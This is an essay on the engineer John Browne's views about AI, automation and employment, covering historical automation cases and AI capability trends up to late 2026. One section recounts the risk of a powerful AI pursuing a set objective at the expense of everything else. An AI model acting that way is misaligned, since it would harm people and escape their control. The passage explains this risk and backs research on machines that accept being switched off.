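# John Browne on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

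## Who John Browne is and what he has said about AI and jobs

John Browne, Lord Browne of Madingley (born 1948), is a British engineer and businessman who was group chief executive of the oil company BP from 1995 to 2007. He joined BP as an apprentice in 1966, while reading physics at Cambridge, and later took a business degree at Stanford. He was a non-executive director of the chipmaker Intel from 1997 to 2006 and president of the Royal Academy of Engineering from 2006 to 2011. Since 2001 he has sat in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, a member of no party. In 2010 he led a review of university funding in England, and since 2021 he has co-chaired the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister.

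Browne is optimistic about AI and work. In *Make, Think, Imagine* (2019), a survey of what engineers have done and may do next, he argues that societies should not slow technological advance for fear of its effects, including job losses. He is neither a labour economist nor an AI researcher, and his few direct remarks on jobs are in passages of that book, part of one public talk, and scattered lines in interviews and company statements. Because the record is so small, it matters whether a statement comes from Browne himself, a reviewer paraphrasing him, or an organisation introducing him.

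Automation means using a machine or program to do a task that a person used to do. Most jobs involve many tasks, so automating one may not eliminate the job. Job displacement is the loss of particular jobs because machines take over their tasks, whether or not other jobs appear. Technological unemployment is lasting unemployment that arises because machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it. If a town loses its mill to better looms elsewhere, that is job displacement, even if the country as a whole stays fully employed. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, means building programs that derive their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. It allows more tasks to be automated because programmers no longer have to spell out how to do them.

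### His interests in technology companies

Browne chaired the UK arm of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from 2015. In *Engineering the future* (Marsh, 2020), he told the journalist Alec Marsh that he took the post because the company was doing "very leading-edge activity", and that in 2015 it was not yet so sensitive. *Huawei UK chairman steps down ahead of 5G network ban* (Giordano, 2020) reported on 14 July 2020 that he would leave in September, six months early, as ministers prepared to shut Huawei out of Britain's 5G network.

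In May 2020 Browne had also joined the board of SparkCognition, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells AI software to industry, for example to predict when equipment will fail. He became its chairman in February 2022. The UK government's biography of him, *Lord Browne of Madingley*, also lists him as chairman of Windward, which sells predictive intelligence on shipping, and of BeyondNetZero, a climate fund that invests in some companies that use AI.

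These dates affect how to read his optimism. When *Make, Think, Imagine* came out in May 2019, Browne was chairing Huawei's UK board and had not yet joined SparkCognition. He took his SparkCognition seat a year later, so it cannot explain what he wrote in the book, though the book may well have helped him get the seat. He also criticised China while holding the Huawei post. In The Guardian's *Ex-BP boss John Browne* (2019), an interview from June of that year, he said it was wrong that China uses facial recognition to identify ethnic groups and keep them under control. His later statements for SparkCognition count for very little as evidence about employment, because he was speaking as a director on behalf of a firm whose product is automation.

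### The record, from *Connect* to 2026

The earliest item is a talk for the video site Big Think about *Connect* (2015), Browne's book on how companies should deal with society. In its written introduction, Big Think asks what automation will do to workers and their communities, but Browne doesn't answer that in the talk. He says AI may "change the way in which labor works", names this as the first of three trends that companies should think about, and then turns to whether companies will become less human. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had told him that corporations were already robots. Browne replied that they absolutely should not be, because they are part of "the human fabric of society". He ends by hoping that AI, with its access to more data, might help with problems such as obesity and climate change.

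Browne published *Make, Think, Imagine* in 2019 and gave a round of interviews and talks alongside it. His most direct public remarks on jobs come from one of these, at Columbia University on 4 September 2019. According to Columbia SIPA's *Engineers Run the World* (2019), he answered the fear that robots will eliminate jobs by pointing to the history of working hours. More than 120 years ago, he said, the average working week was 70 hours, and the industrial revolution and labour laws have since brought it down to 35. "Why can't it be 17-and-a-half?" he asked. He added that automation and engineering produce the consequences, "but the solution is in public policy".

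The reasoning seems to be that a society which needs half as much labour can halve everyone's hours instead of putting half its workers out of a job. Machines alone do not bring this about, because an employer who needs half the labour can just as easily dismiss half the staff, and a worker on half the hours needs twice the hourly wage to earn the same income. Browne evidently saw some of this, since he gave labour laws part of the credit for the 35-hour week. But in Columbia SIPA's account, he put the next halving to the audience as a question rather than a proposal, and named no policy that would produce it.

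Browne's fullest statement of his views on AI is *Don't Panic about AI*, an essay he published in Scientific American in December 2019. In it he doubts that machines will ever match general human intelligence and argues that engineers should concentrate on how people can keep them under control. The essay does not discuss employment, so any views on jobs attributed to him from it are inferences.

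Fewer of his comments are on record after that. When he joined SparkCognition's board in May 2020, he said in the company's announcement (SparkCognition, 2020) that traditional ways of working were changing dramatically "across all sectors" and that the AI revolution was accelerating. This was two months into the pandemic lockdowns, so he may have been thinking of more than AI. When he became chairman, SparkCognition (2022) quoted him on helping businesses "realize the full potential of artificial intelligence", but the quotation did not mention their employees.

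In a more substantial conversation with Marsh in July 2020, Browne said that a nation of Britain's size cannot live on services alone and needs to make things. He also complained that Britain is very good at science but poor at profiting from it. Four great British companies in data science and AI, including DeepMind, had all gone to American owners, he said. He blamed culture, particularly a shortage of financiers who understand science and of chief executives with engineering backgrounds. He was not talking about automation, but his complaint is relevant to his optimism about it, because even if a technology creates work as well as destroying it, the new work may be in a different country.

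By December 2025 he was talking about AI mainly as an investor. In Cleaning Up's *Honey, I Shrunk the Oil And Gas Sector* (2025), a podcast recorded before a live audience, the host Michael Liebreich asked him whether AI was a bubble. "We'll know when it bursts," said Browne. He praised Technosylva, a company in his fund's portfolio whose software combines maps of power lines with data on vegetation and weather to identify where a wildfire might start and show utilities which parts of the network to shut down. He was also enthusiastic about AI in the laboratory, where researchers who once had to find useful enzymes one by one can now search for them much faster. He said that people have "got to be trained and looked after", but he was referring to the skilled staff needed for the energy transition, not to workers displaced by AI. The Council for Science and Technology, which he co-chairs,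 has also published a report urging Britain to build an AI chip design industry. Its recommendations on skills concern the people who would design the chips, and they are the committee's advice rather than a personal statement by Browne.

The latest item is *Ex-BP Boss Lord Browne* (White, 2026), an interview from 27 November 2026 in *The House*, a magazine about Parliament. The magazine summarises it as a conversation about energy, BP and Huawei with "a man re-examining his own legacy".

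### The thesis of *Make, Think, Imagine*

Browne wrote the book with the help of Ben Martynoga, a neuroscientist turned science writer, and drew on more than a hundred interviews. Its ten chapters cover large areas of human activity and have titles such as "Build", "Move" and "Energise". AI and robots are only some of its topics, alongside bridges, batteries and drug delivery.

Browne argues in the first chapter that engineering drives progress. He told Marsh that civilisation rests on engineering, which turns discoveries into things people can use, although people tend to think of civilisation as built on music, art or drama. He grants that every product also does harm. Antibiotics breed resistant germs, for example, and satellite navigation weakens people's ability to find their own way. "Progress is not delivered with an instruction manual," he writes, in a passage quoted in the Kirkus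 review of *Make, Think, Imagine*. The main claim of his thesis is that more engineering can almost always counter the harm.

Browne (2019) argues for this in *Make, think, imagine*, in an extract on the website of the engineering prize that he chairs. His example is cancer treatment, where one engineered product causes suffering and another reduces it. Most chemotherapy drugs are poisons, and doctors often have to try them on a patient one after another, over weeks, to find one that works. The laboratory of the American engineer Robert Langer built a resin rod, slightly smaller than a grain of rice, with dozens of tiny reservoirs that each hold a different drug. A needle places the rod in the tumour. The next day a slightly larger needle removes it with the surrounding cells, and technicians look to see which drug killed those cells best. The device was still in clinical trials when Browne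 wrote.

It is less clear that the pattern carries over to work. Langer's device helps the same patients whom the drugs would have harmed, but there is no particular reason why a job created by a new machine should go to the person whom the last machine displaced. Time is also a problem, as Browne's own favourite example shows. He told Marsh that fossil fuels lifted people out of poverty and also caused climate change, and that the answer is "more engineering, not less". In the same interview he admitted that the technologies for capturing emissions exist but are too expensive. A remedy can go unused for decades while the harm continues, and a displaced worker of fifty cannot wait that long. Perhaps this is why, when he discussed jobs at Columbia, he departed from his usual formula and looked to public policy for the solution.

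Browne's refusal to slow innovation down follows from this thesis. He rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that a society should hold back a technology until it can exclude the risks. If every product has unintended consequences, and if much depends on how people use it, then waiting cannot exclude the risks, and a strict version of the rule would have stopped nearly everything. Delay also harms the people the technology would have helped. And if the remedy for one technology's harm is usually another technology, slowing innovation in general delays the remedies too.

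Browne does, however, accept limits on some technologies. He told The Guardian that some advances "are not good for humans until they are confined in the right way", and gave fissile material and pathogens as examples. Speaking as a gay man, he said that Stanford software that guesses from a face whether someone is gay "is not a good thing to have", which is an objection to the software itself and not just to its misuse. At Columbia he said that the real question about a product is whether people should build it, and that policymakers and other non-engineers have to answer it. This implies that the answer will sometimes be no. He opposes a general slowdown but leaves room for bans and controls on particular uses. He has not said whether he would restrict automation that puts many people out of work.

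In the book, Browne concedes that robots and AI "could cause large-scale unemployment", a phrase that gives no estimate of how likely this is. The book is generally more optimistic. In Kirkus Reviews' paraphrase, people have predicted mass unemployment since the 1960s, but automation has so far created many jobs and eliminated far fewer. Because Browne accepts that the harm is possible, his case against slowing down has to rest on societies being able to repair it.

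### How reviewers received the book

The book made the longlist for the 2019 Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year. The publisher's blurb quotes the Financial Times, which called it "a much-needed antidote to pervasive pessimism" (The Nile, *Make, Think, Imagine*). Kirkus Reviews found it thoughtful. In India, Rizvi (2019), in *Towards A Better Future*, liked that Browne refuses to choose between optimism and pessimism and that he trusts institutions that can hold technology to account.

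The most common complaint about Browne's book was that it is thin. Publishers Weekly's review, *Make, Think, Imagine* (2019), called it a "measured, rather superficial survey" that would leave both enthusiasts and sceptics wishing Browne had gone further into the controversies. Inside Higher Ed's *'Make, Think, Imagine' and the Current Anti-Tech Zeitgeist* (2019) favoured books of this kind but regretted that this one "never entirely comes together". It argued that Browne had tried to cover too much and that readers who already knew something about AI or self-driving cars would find his treatment of them superficial, which is a serious criticism for anyone who wants to use the book as an authority on automation.

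The Spectator Australia's *Towards a technological utopia* (2019) was warmer about the writing, which the reviewer found engaging and stimulating, but harsher about two faults. The reviewer found "a disappointing stream of platitudes" on energy, the subject Browne knows best. The reviewer called the other fault "near-fatal": almost all the people whose views support the thesis are white and western, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean engineers barely appear, although China by then led the United States in patent applications. This gap is odd given that Browne was chairman of Huawei's British arm.

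## What earlier machines did to jobs, and what Browne concludes

Browne's optimism about jobs rests on his reading of history. The second chapter of *Make, Think, Imagine*, on manufacturing, includes four cases that bear on employment. France gave up a better way of making muskets because artisans objected. Henry Ford cut the labour needed to build a car and sold far more cars. The first industrial robot, Unimate, went into use in 1961. Mercedes-Benz took some robots off its production line and brought people back. Browne seems to want readers to conclude that a country suffers when it protects old jobs from machines, that cheaper production creates demand and therefore work, and that people will still be needed alongside machines.

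### The musket factory at Roanne

In the eighteenth century a gunsmith filed each part of a musket until it fitted the parts around it, so a soldier could not replace a broken part with one from another gun. Honoré Blanc, a Paris gunsmith, shaped the parts of the firing mechanism, called the lock, to a master pattern and checked them with gauges so any part would fit any lock. In 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then the American ambassador, watched him assemble working locks from bins of mixed parts. Browne says France shut the method down in 1807 under pressure from artisans.

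The historian Ken Alder, who wrote the main study of the episode, supports the date but only part of the explanation. According to *Engineering the Revolution*, a London Review of Books review of Alder's book, artisans and arms merchants had resisted the artillery's engineers for decades, and Blanc worked in a dungeon at Vincennes partly for his own protection. But Jean-Jacques-Basilien Gassendi, whom Napoleon had put in charge of the artillery, brought about the closure of Blanc's later factory at Roanne. Gassendi disliked state production and thought the trade should include both skilled artisans and private entrepreneurs. He staged tests in which as few as 3 per cent of Blanc's locks were interchangeable. Roanne was also expensive to run, and its workers still filed many parts by hand.

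Other accounts based on Alder assign the blame differently. Baudin, in *Review of “Engineering the Revolution” by Ken Alder*, concludes that the established arms industry blocked a method that could have worked. This is close to Browne's version, although the industry consisted of contractors as well as craftsmen. The University of Houston's *Interchangeable Parts* attributes almost the opposite motive to the state, saying that Blanc's use of unskilled labour freed manufacturers from government control over the old crafts and that officials wanted that control back. So artisans did oppose Blanc, and Gassendi took their side, but Gassendi's reason was his own theory of how France should make guns.

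Browne's broader point has better support than his example. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, argues in a talk published by the University of Oxford that French governments of the revolutionary era were too weak to put down riots against machinery, while British governments could and did. He considers this one of the main reasons Britain industrialised first. The argument is uncomfortable for an optimist because Britain used force against workers. The army it sent against the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, was larger than the one Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808.

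What followed in America also gives some support to the artisans' fears. The United States government spent decades developing interchangeable parts at its own armouries. Brand's *Digression 1*, a popular history of precision manufacturing, describes the effect on workers. At Springfield, Thomas Blanchard's machines for carving gunstocks let 17 men do the work of 75. At Harpers Ferry, John Hall put boys of twelve to fifteen in charge of his machines at 35 cents a day, while the skilled men in his shop earned $1.75. Hall needed as many mechanics to maintain the machines as operators to run them, so skilled work did not disappear. But a gunsmith whose skill was filing locks had good reason to expect that he would not be needed under the new system.

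### Ford and the arithmetic of employment

Ford is a much stronger case for Browne. Until the summer of 1913, workers at the Highland Park plant in Michigan assembled each Model T chassis on one spot, which took 12.5 hours of labour. Ford's engineers then had the chassis move past workers who each did one small task. By December the labour had fallen to 2 hours and 38 minutes, according to *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025). Assembly Magazine reports that further adjustments cut this to 93 minutes by the spring of 1914.

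These are times for assembling the chassis, and they leave out the many hours spent making the engine, the body and the parts, though Browne and a museum caption, The Henry Ford's *Car Body Assembly Line at Ford's Highland Park Plant, circa 1914*, give them as times per car. The price took about a year longer to halve than Browne says, who dates the change to between 1909 and 1914. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) lists a price of $950 in 1910, $550 in 1914 and $490 in 1915.

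The effect on jobs depends on a simple identity:

hours of work = number of cars × hours of labour per car

If labour per car falls to an eighth, the company has to build eight times as many cars to need the same hours. Ford's labour per chassis fell by about that much. Output eventually grew enough to restore the total hours at this one stage, but this took most of a decade, even for one of the most successful products in industrial history. Ford built 170,211 Model Ts in 1913, by the count of Eli and colleagues, and at 12.5 hours each their chassis would take 2.1 million hours. It built a little over 900,000 cars in 1920, and at 93 minutes each their chassis would take 1.4 million hours, a third less than in 1913. The total passed the 1913 level only near the peak of 1923, when Ford built more than two million cars and the total reached about 3.1 million hours.

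Ford's total workforce recovered much sooner. It averaged 13,623 people in 1913, 12,115 in 1914 and 18,028 in 1915, according to Raff and Summers. Chassis assembly was only one kind of work at the plant, and labour in the rest of the process fell by less. But the company's headcount makes the effect on employment look better than it was, because Ford was starting to make parts that it used to buy from outside machine shops. Some of the new jobs at Highland Park had moved there from these suppliers. The shift to making parts in-house also explains why output per employee fell from about 24 cars in 1908, when Ford had 450 employees, to only 18 in 1913, when it had about 14,000, although its methods had improved enormously.

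The whole industry therefore gives a better picture. In 1914 Ford's 13,000 employees built 260,722 cars, while 66,350 people at all the other American carmakers built 286,770. If the other companies had matched Ford's output per worker without selling any more cars, they would have needed about 14,300 people, and some 52,000 would have lost their jobs. This estimate overstates the danger, since many of the rival cars were bigger and more elaborate than a Model T. Still, it gives an idea of how much demand had to grow to keep people in work as Ford's methods spread.

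Demand grew because the car had started out as a luxury, and in 1909 mostly rich people owned one. Each price cut brought in buyers who had never been able to afford a car, many of them in farming states. Eli and colleagues find that the Model T expanded the market instead of just taking sales from other makes. An industry whose customers already have as much of its product as they want cannot count on such growth. If people buy only slightly more when the price falls, the industry sheds workers as it becomes more productive, as happened in farming.

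Demand can also fail to grow enough because labour is only a small part of the cost. In December 1913 a Model T chassis cost Ford about $162, of which $17 was labour, $122 materials and the rest overhead. Suppose Ford had then halved the labour per chassis again and passed the whole saving to buyers. The cost of the chassis would have fallen by about 5 per cent, but sales would have had to double to keep total working hours the same. Savings on labour alone could hardly have doubled sales, which also depended on cheaper materials, better roads, credit and a growing network of dealers.

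When a machine removes all the labor from a task, no increase in demand can preserve the jobs. Frey begins his talk with the lamplighters, who walked the streets with torches until electric lamps switched on from a substation made them redundant. Cities went on to install many more lamps, but none of the new ones needed a lamplighter. Any new work then has to come from elsewhere in the economy. The car created plenty of such work. Ford alone had about 1,500 dealers in early 1909 and some 9,400 in 1923, and Frey points to the shops and other businesses that grew up as people began to drive. Nobody could have predicted these jobs from the hours saved at Highland Park.

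The new factory jobs also required much less skill than the old ones. In 1910 about two-thirds of Ford's workers were foremen or mechanics whom the company rated as skilled. A few years later most jobs consisted of a few movements that a newcomer could master in five to ten minutes. Workers hated the work, and one said that if he kept putting on the same nut he would end up "in the Pontiac bughouse", meaning the local asylum. More than 50,000 workers left in 1913, when the workforce averaged under 14,000.

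In January 1914 Ford responded with a minimum wage of five dollars for an eight-hour day, which doubled most workers' pay. Annual turnover fell from 370 per cent to 54 per cent, though a local recession also discouraged people from leaving. Of Browne's cases, this comes closest to the future he imagined at Columbia, in which people work shorter hours as machines do more. But Ford had unusually large profits to share. The Model T had 96 per cent of the market for cars under $600, and Raff and Summers quote an executive at another Detroit carmaker who expected to keep paying the prevailing wage. Most employers who automate have neither such large profits nor such high turnover, so the five-dollar day is weak evidence of what they would do.

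### From Unimate to the robots of 2026

Unimate was a mechanical arm that repeated a stored sequence of movements. General Motors installed it at a New Jersey plant in 1961 to lift hot castings out of a machine, a job that could burn or maim a person. The case shows why people might welcome a robot, but it is less useful as evidence about employment, because one machine at one plant had no measurable effect on it, and later robots took over welding and painting work that had given many people a reasonable living.

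Mercedes-Benz seems to be a counterexample. In 2016 the company said it was replacing some of the large robots on its production lines with people, because customers could choose from so many options that no two cars in a row might be alike. Engineers had to reprogram and realign a robot for each change, whereas a worker could pick up a different part. Browne is right that this shows automation can be reversed when it doesn't pay. However, Mercedes still planned to use smaller robots alongside its workers. Its decision depended on how inflexible robots were at the time, and engineers have since been working to make them more flexible.

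Robots have made some progress since 2019. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robot had spent about ten months at BMW's South Carolina plant, where it loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. In January 2026 Hyundai announced that humanoid robots from Boston Dynamics, which it controls, would start work at its Georgia plant in 2028, at first putting parts in order for assembly. These jobs are simple compared with fitting a wiring harness or a dashboard, which people still mostly do. But machine learning lets a robot cope with some variation in its surroundings without a programmer's help, so the Mercedes case supports Browne less strongly now than it did in 2019.

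### The automation alarm of the 1960s

In the year Unimate started work, the United States was coming out of a recession. Unemployment had risen from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and many people blamed machines. "The Automation Jobless", a *Time* article from February 1961 quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, warned that automation was spreading from factories to offices and that the new industries had few jobs for the unskilled. In May, in the speech where he proposed sending a man to the moon, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

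Browne answers this earlier alarm by saying, in Kirkus Reviews' paraphrase, that automation has created far more jobs than it has eliminated. The economist David Ricardo had already concluded in 1821 that machinery could make part of the working population redundant. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, an edited lecture from 1965, cites a mathematician's 1949 prediction of "a decade or more of ruin and despair". American civilian employment instead rose from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955.

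Browne's claim that these forecasts failed is well supported, but his claim that automation created more jobs than it eliminated is harder to establish. A rise in total employment is not enough to show it, because employment can grow when the population grows or when governments and households spend more, even while automation on its own reduces it. One would need to know how many jobs there would have been without automation.

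President Johnson set up a US government commission to study the matter in 1964. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission accepted that machines displaced particular workers in particular places, but it blamed the high overall unemployment of the preceding years on weak demand for goods and services. It credited the recovery to five years of expansionary government budgets, and held that governments had a continuous duty to keep purchasing power in line with what the economy could produce.

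The commission's conclusion is close to Browne's, but it depends on the government keeping demand up, a condition missing from Kirkus Reviews' version of his argument. If the government had not done so, the same machines might have left many more people idle. The commission also did not think that growth would take care of everyone. It recommended that the government act as employer of last resort, put a floor under family incomes, provide fourteen years of free education and help families move out of declining areas. Browne took a similar view when he said at Columbia that the solution lay in public policy, but the commission was far more specific about the policy.

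### New work, and how long people waited for it

The best evidence for Browne's optimism comes from research on new work, the tasks and occupations that did not exist before a technology or the wealth it brought. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues compared the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has used since 1940 and found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. A forecast made in 1940 from the jobs of the day would have missed most of the work people did in 2018, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that only count the jobs machines can take.

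Automation did not necessarily create these jobs. Autor and colleagues distinguish between inventions that take over people's tasks and inventions that make people's work more valuable, and they find that new work comes from the second kind and from rising demand. Where inventions mainly automate, fewer new kinds of job appear. Until about 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. Extending the pattern to AI also assumes that people will do the new work, which some pessimists deny.

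The British Academy's *AI and work evidence review* has similar findings. Recent automation does not seem to have reduced total employment, because growth in services has typically made up for losses in manufacturing. But factory workers with little education have lost income, and the studies reviewed do not make clear whether the new service jobs are as good as the ones lost. These workers would still be worse off even if Browne's claim about the number of jobs is correct.

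The Industrial Revolution is the most serious historical objection to Browne's optimism, and Kirkus Reviews notes that he skims over it. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose account of the misery of Manchester workers in the 1840s was fair. Engels was wrong about the future, though, as wages then rose strongly.

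Frey says the stagnation lasted about seven decades and that pay at the bottom probably fell. He admits that the wage records are poor, but other evidence supports them. People born in 1850 were shorter than people born in 1750, partly because families who lost their work in cottage industry ate worse. Factories were hiring throughout these years, so most of the harm would not show up in a count of jobs. A weaver who lost his living to a power loom might find other work at lower pay, and his children might do no better.

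Browne can fairly reply that nearly everyone's descendants ended up much richer, and that Britain in 1800 had almost none of the schools, unions or social insurance that might have spread the gains sooner. If so, the outcome depended more on institutions than on machines, as he implied at Columbia. But the people who smashed the machines were right about their own prospects. Frey remarks that economists seldom specify how long the "short run" lasts, and in this case most of the affected workers died before it ended.

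## Why Browne expects AI to remain a tool for people

In *Don't Panic about AI*, which Scientific American published on 10 December 2019, Browne explained why he did not expect AI to be able to do everything a person can. Earlier machines, such as looms and assembly lines, left plenty of work that only people could do. That history would be a poor guide if AI could match people at everything, because machines might then take the new work along with the old.

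### The argument of the essay

Browne starts from the AI systems of the time, which traded shares, translated languages and were beginning to drive cars. Some were faster and more perceptive than people, but only at the tasks their designers built them for. He calls such systems narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Browne uses the term to mean a machine with human-like general intelligence.

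Browne doubts AGI will come soon, mainly because the researchers he interviewed doubted it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told him that it was "several algorithmic breakthroughs away". Tong Zhang, who had run AI research at the Chinese company Tencent, saw many obstacles. The MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal saw no practical reason for anyone to build it in the near future. Mark James, of the AI company Beyond Limits, thought the field would have to "rethink the problem from square one" to get a really human-like machine.

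Browne agrees with James and adds that engineers cannot build something they cannot define. Nobody has worked out what human intelligence is, and it may be many things, such as emotional, musical and mathematical intelligence. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was then chief scientist at Uber, told Browne that he did not think general intelligence exists. Browne concludes that if it doesn't, there is no hope of building it.

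The essay's advice to engineers draws on Michael Jordan, another Berkeley researcher. Jordan pointed out that civil engineering did not develop through attempts to build an artificial bricklayer, so there is no reason to expect most progress in computing to come from attempts to build an artificial brain. Browne thinks engineers should instead build systems that think in ways people cannot, for example by weighing millions of variables at once or combining messy data from many sources. He also thinks engineers should keep these systems controllable and responsive to what people need.

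These steps are not equally strong. Russell and Zhang were talking about how far off AGI was, and something that needs several breakthroughs may still arrive within a few decades. Only the argument about definitions could show that AGI is impossible, and machine learning gives a good reason to doubt that argument. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face recognisable, yet engineers can train a program to recognise one without a definition, using enough photographs and a way to score the results. Ghahramani's view can also be used against Browne's conclusion. He told Browne that the human brain is not the pinnacle of intelligence, in which case a machine might overtake people without ever resembling them.

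### The dangers he accepts

Despite the essay's title, Browne takes the risks of AGI seriously. He agrees with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that the gravest danger is a machine that pursues a set objective at the expense of everything else, rather than one that turns against people. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Browne supports Russell's work on machines that are uncertain about their objectives and try to learn what people want. Such a machine would let people switch it off because it allows that it may have misunderstood them.

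In Scientific American, Browne also makes a more doubtful claim, that if human-like general intelligence is impossible, "many concerns about AI evaporate". The danger Bostrom describes requires only a very capable system with the wrong goal, whether or not it is human-like, and Browne himself says that human motives such as aggression are unlikely to be the problem. He still has some concerns, including side effects and malicious use, and he asks for "constructive action and regulation".

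Browne compares AI to nuclear physics. He argues that if people had heard only warnings of nuclear war about early twentieth-century physics, they would have missed the discoveries that came from it. The comparison supports control at least as much as optimism, because governments guard fissile material closely, and Browne had told The Guardian six months earlier that they should.

### What this would mean for jobs

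The essay's implications for jobs have to be inferred. If AI remains a set of tools that each do particular tasks, a job made up of many tasks will lose only some of them, and a worker with good tools will get more done. A translator, for example, might use a program to produce the first draft and spend her time correcting the passages it gets wrong. Browne's remark that as computers become smarter "people will also get smarter and more capable" lends some support to this inference.

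*Making physical things in a digital world*, a second essay, which Browne published while chairing Huawei's UK board, suggests another limit on what AI can take over. Browne is responding to the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2011 that "software is eating the world". He grants that a smartphone has replaced the camera, the diary and the pocket radio, but says that people cannot eat software and that it will not heal, clothe or shelter them. Cutting carbon emissions takes new power sources and networks, and growing cities need transport and buildings. Even the cloud consists of data centres that take up more land and energy as it grows. Digital tools help with all this, he writes, but "cannot confront these problems alone".

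Neither essay is as reassuring about jobs as it might seem. AGI would require one machine that could do everything a person can. Automating a job is much less demanding, because it only requires machines that can do the tasks in that job well enough and cheaply enough. In Jordan's example, civil engineers never built an artificial labourer, but an excavator does the digging that once took a gang of men with shovels. Similarly, a few dozen narrow systems could together do most of an office's work without any of them being intelligent in a human sense.

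The translator isn't safe either, even though part of her job remains. If the program lets her do three times as much, her agency needs three times as much work to keep all its translators busy, and the same arithmetic applied at Ford.

Browne's argument from physical making has a similar gap. He shows that people will go on needing houses, pipes and power stations, but not that people will build them. Mercedes-Benz once took robots off its line because they were too inflexible, but robots have since become more flexible. Much paid work, from bookkeeping to drafting contracts, also involves no physical making. Browne does establish that better software alone will not meet most human needs, so even very capable AI would leave a lot of building to do, some of it for the AI itself.

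### How the picture had changed by late 2026

Browne's description of AI as a collection of single-purpose systems is now out of date. Companies sell general-purpose models that write software, draft documents and work on mathematics, although nobody designed them separately for each task. His doubts about a human-like mind may still be right, but they matter less for employment than they seemed to in 2019, because AI systems can now do many kinds of work without one.

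METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by comparing models with people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to complete the tasks that an AI solves with 50 per cent probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

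In March 2025, the best AI models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

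The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

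A computer can check the answers to these tasks, and models do much worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is hard to use when nobody can quickly tell whether the model succeeded.

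Models are also improving at judgement, though from a low base. Faisal writes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

Trials on real work also show weaker performance than the time horizons do. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal summarises the estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

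Those figures are not directly comparable with METR's working week, because succeeding four times in five is a much stricter test than succeeding half the time. But Naam extrapolated METR's results to the stricter test and got horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. So a large gap remains between benchmarks and the messier tasks people do at work.

This gap is the best current support for the idea that people will keep part of the job. Somebody still has to decide what is worth doing, explain it to the model and notice when the result is wrong. But Browne based his conclusion on the nature of intelligence, which would not change from year to year. The present limits are in reliability and judgement, and engineers are working on both.

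### A proof and a taxi

On the same day as METR's report, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

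In some ways the proof fits Browne's picture of AI as a tool. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, directed the search, starting with an easier version of the mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. But he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and people don't normally give a tool that kind of credit. The result also came without a paper to explain it, and Williams expects mathematicians to spend months looking for the ideas in it. Browne wanted machines that think in ways people cannot, and he hoped they would also make people smarter. Whether they do depends on whether people can follow what the machines produce.

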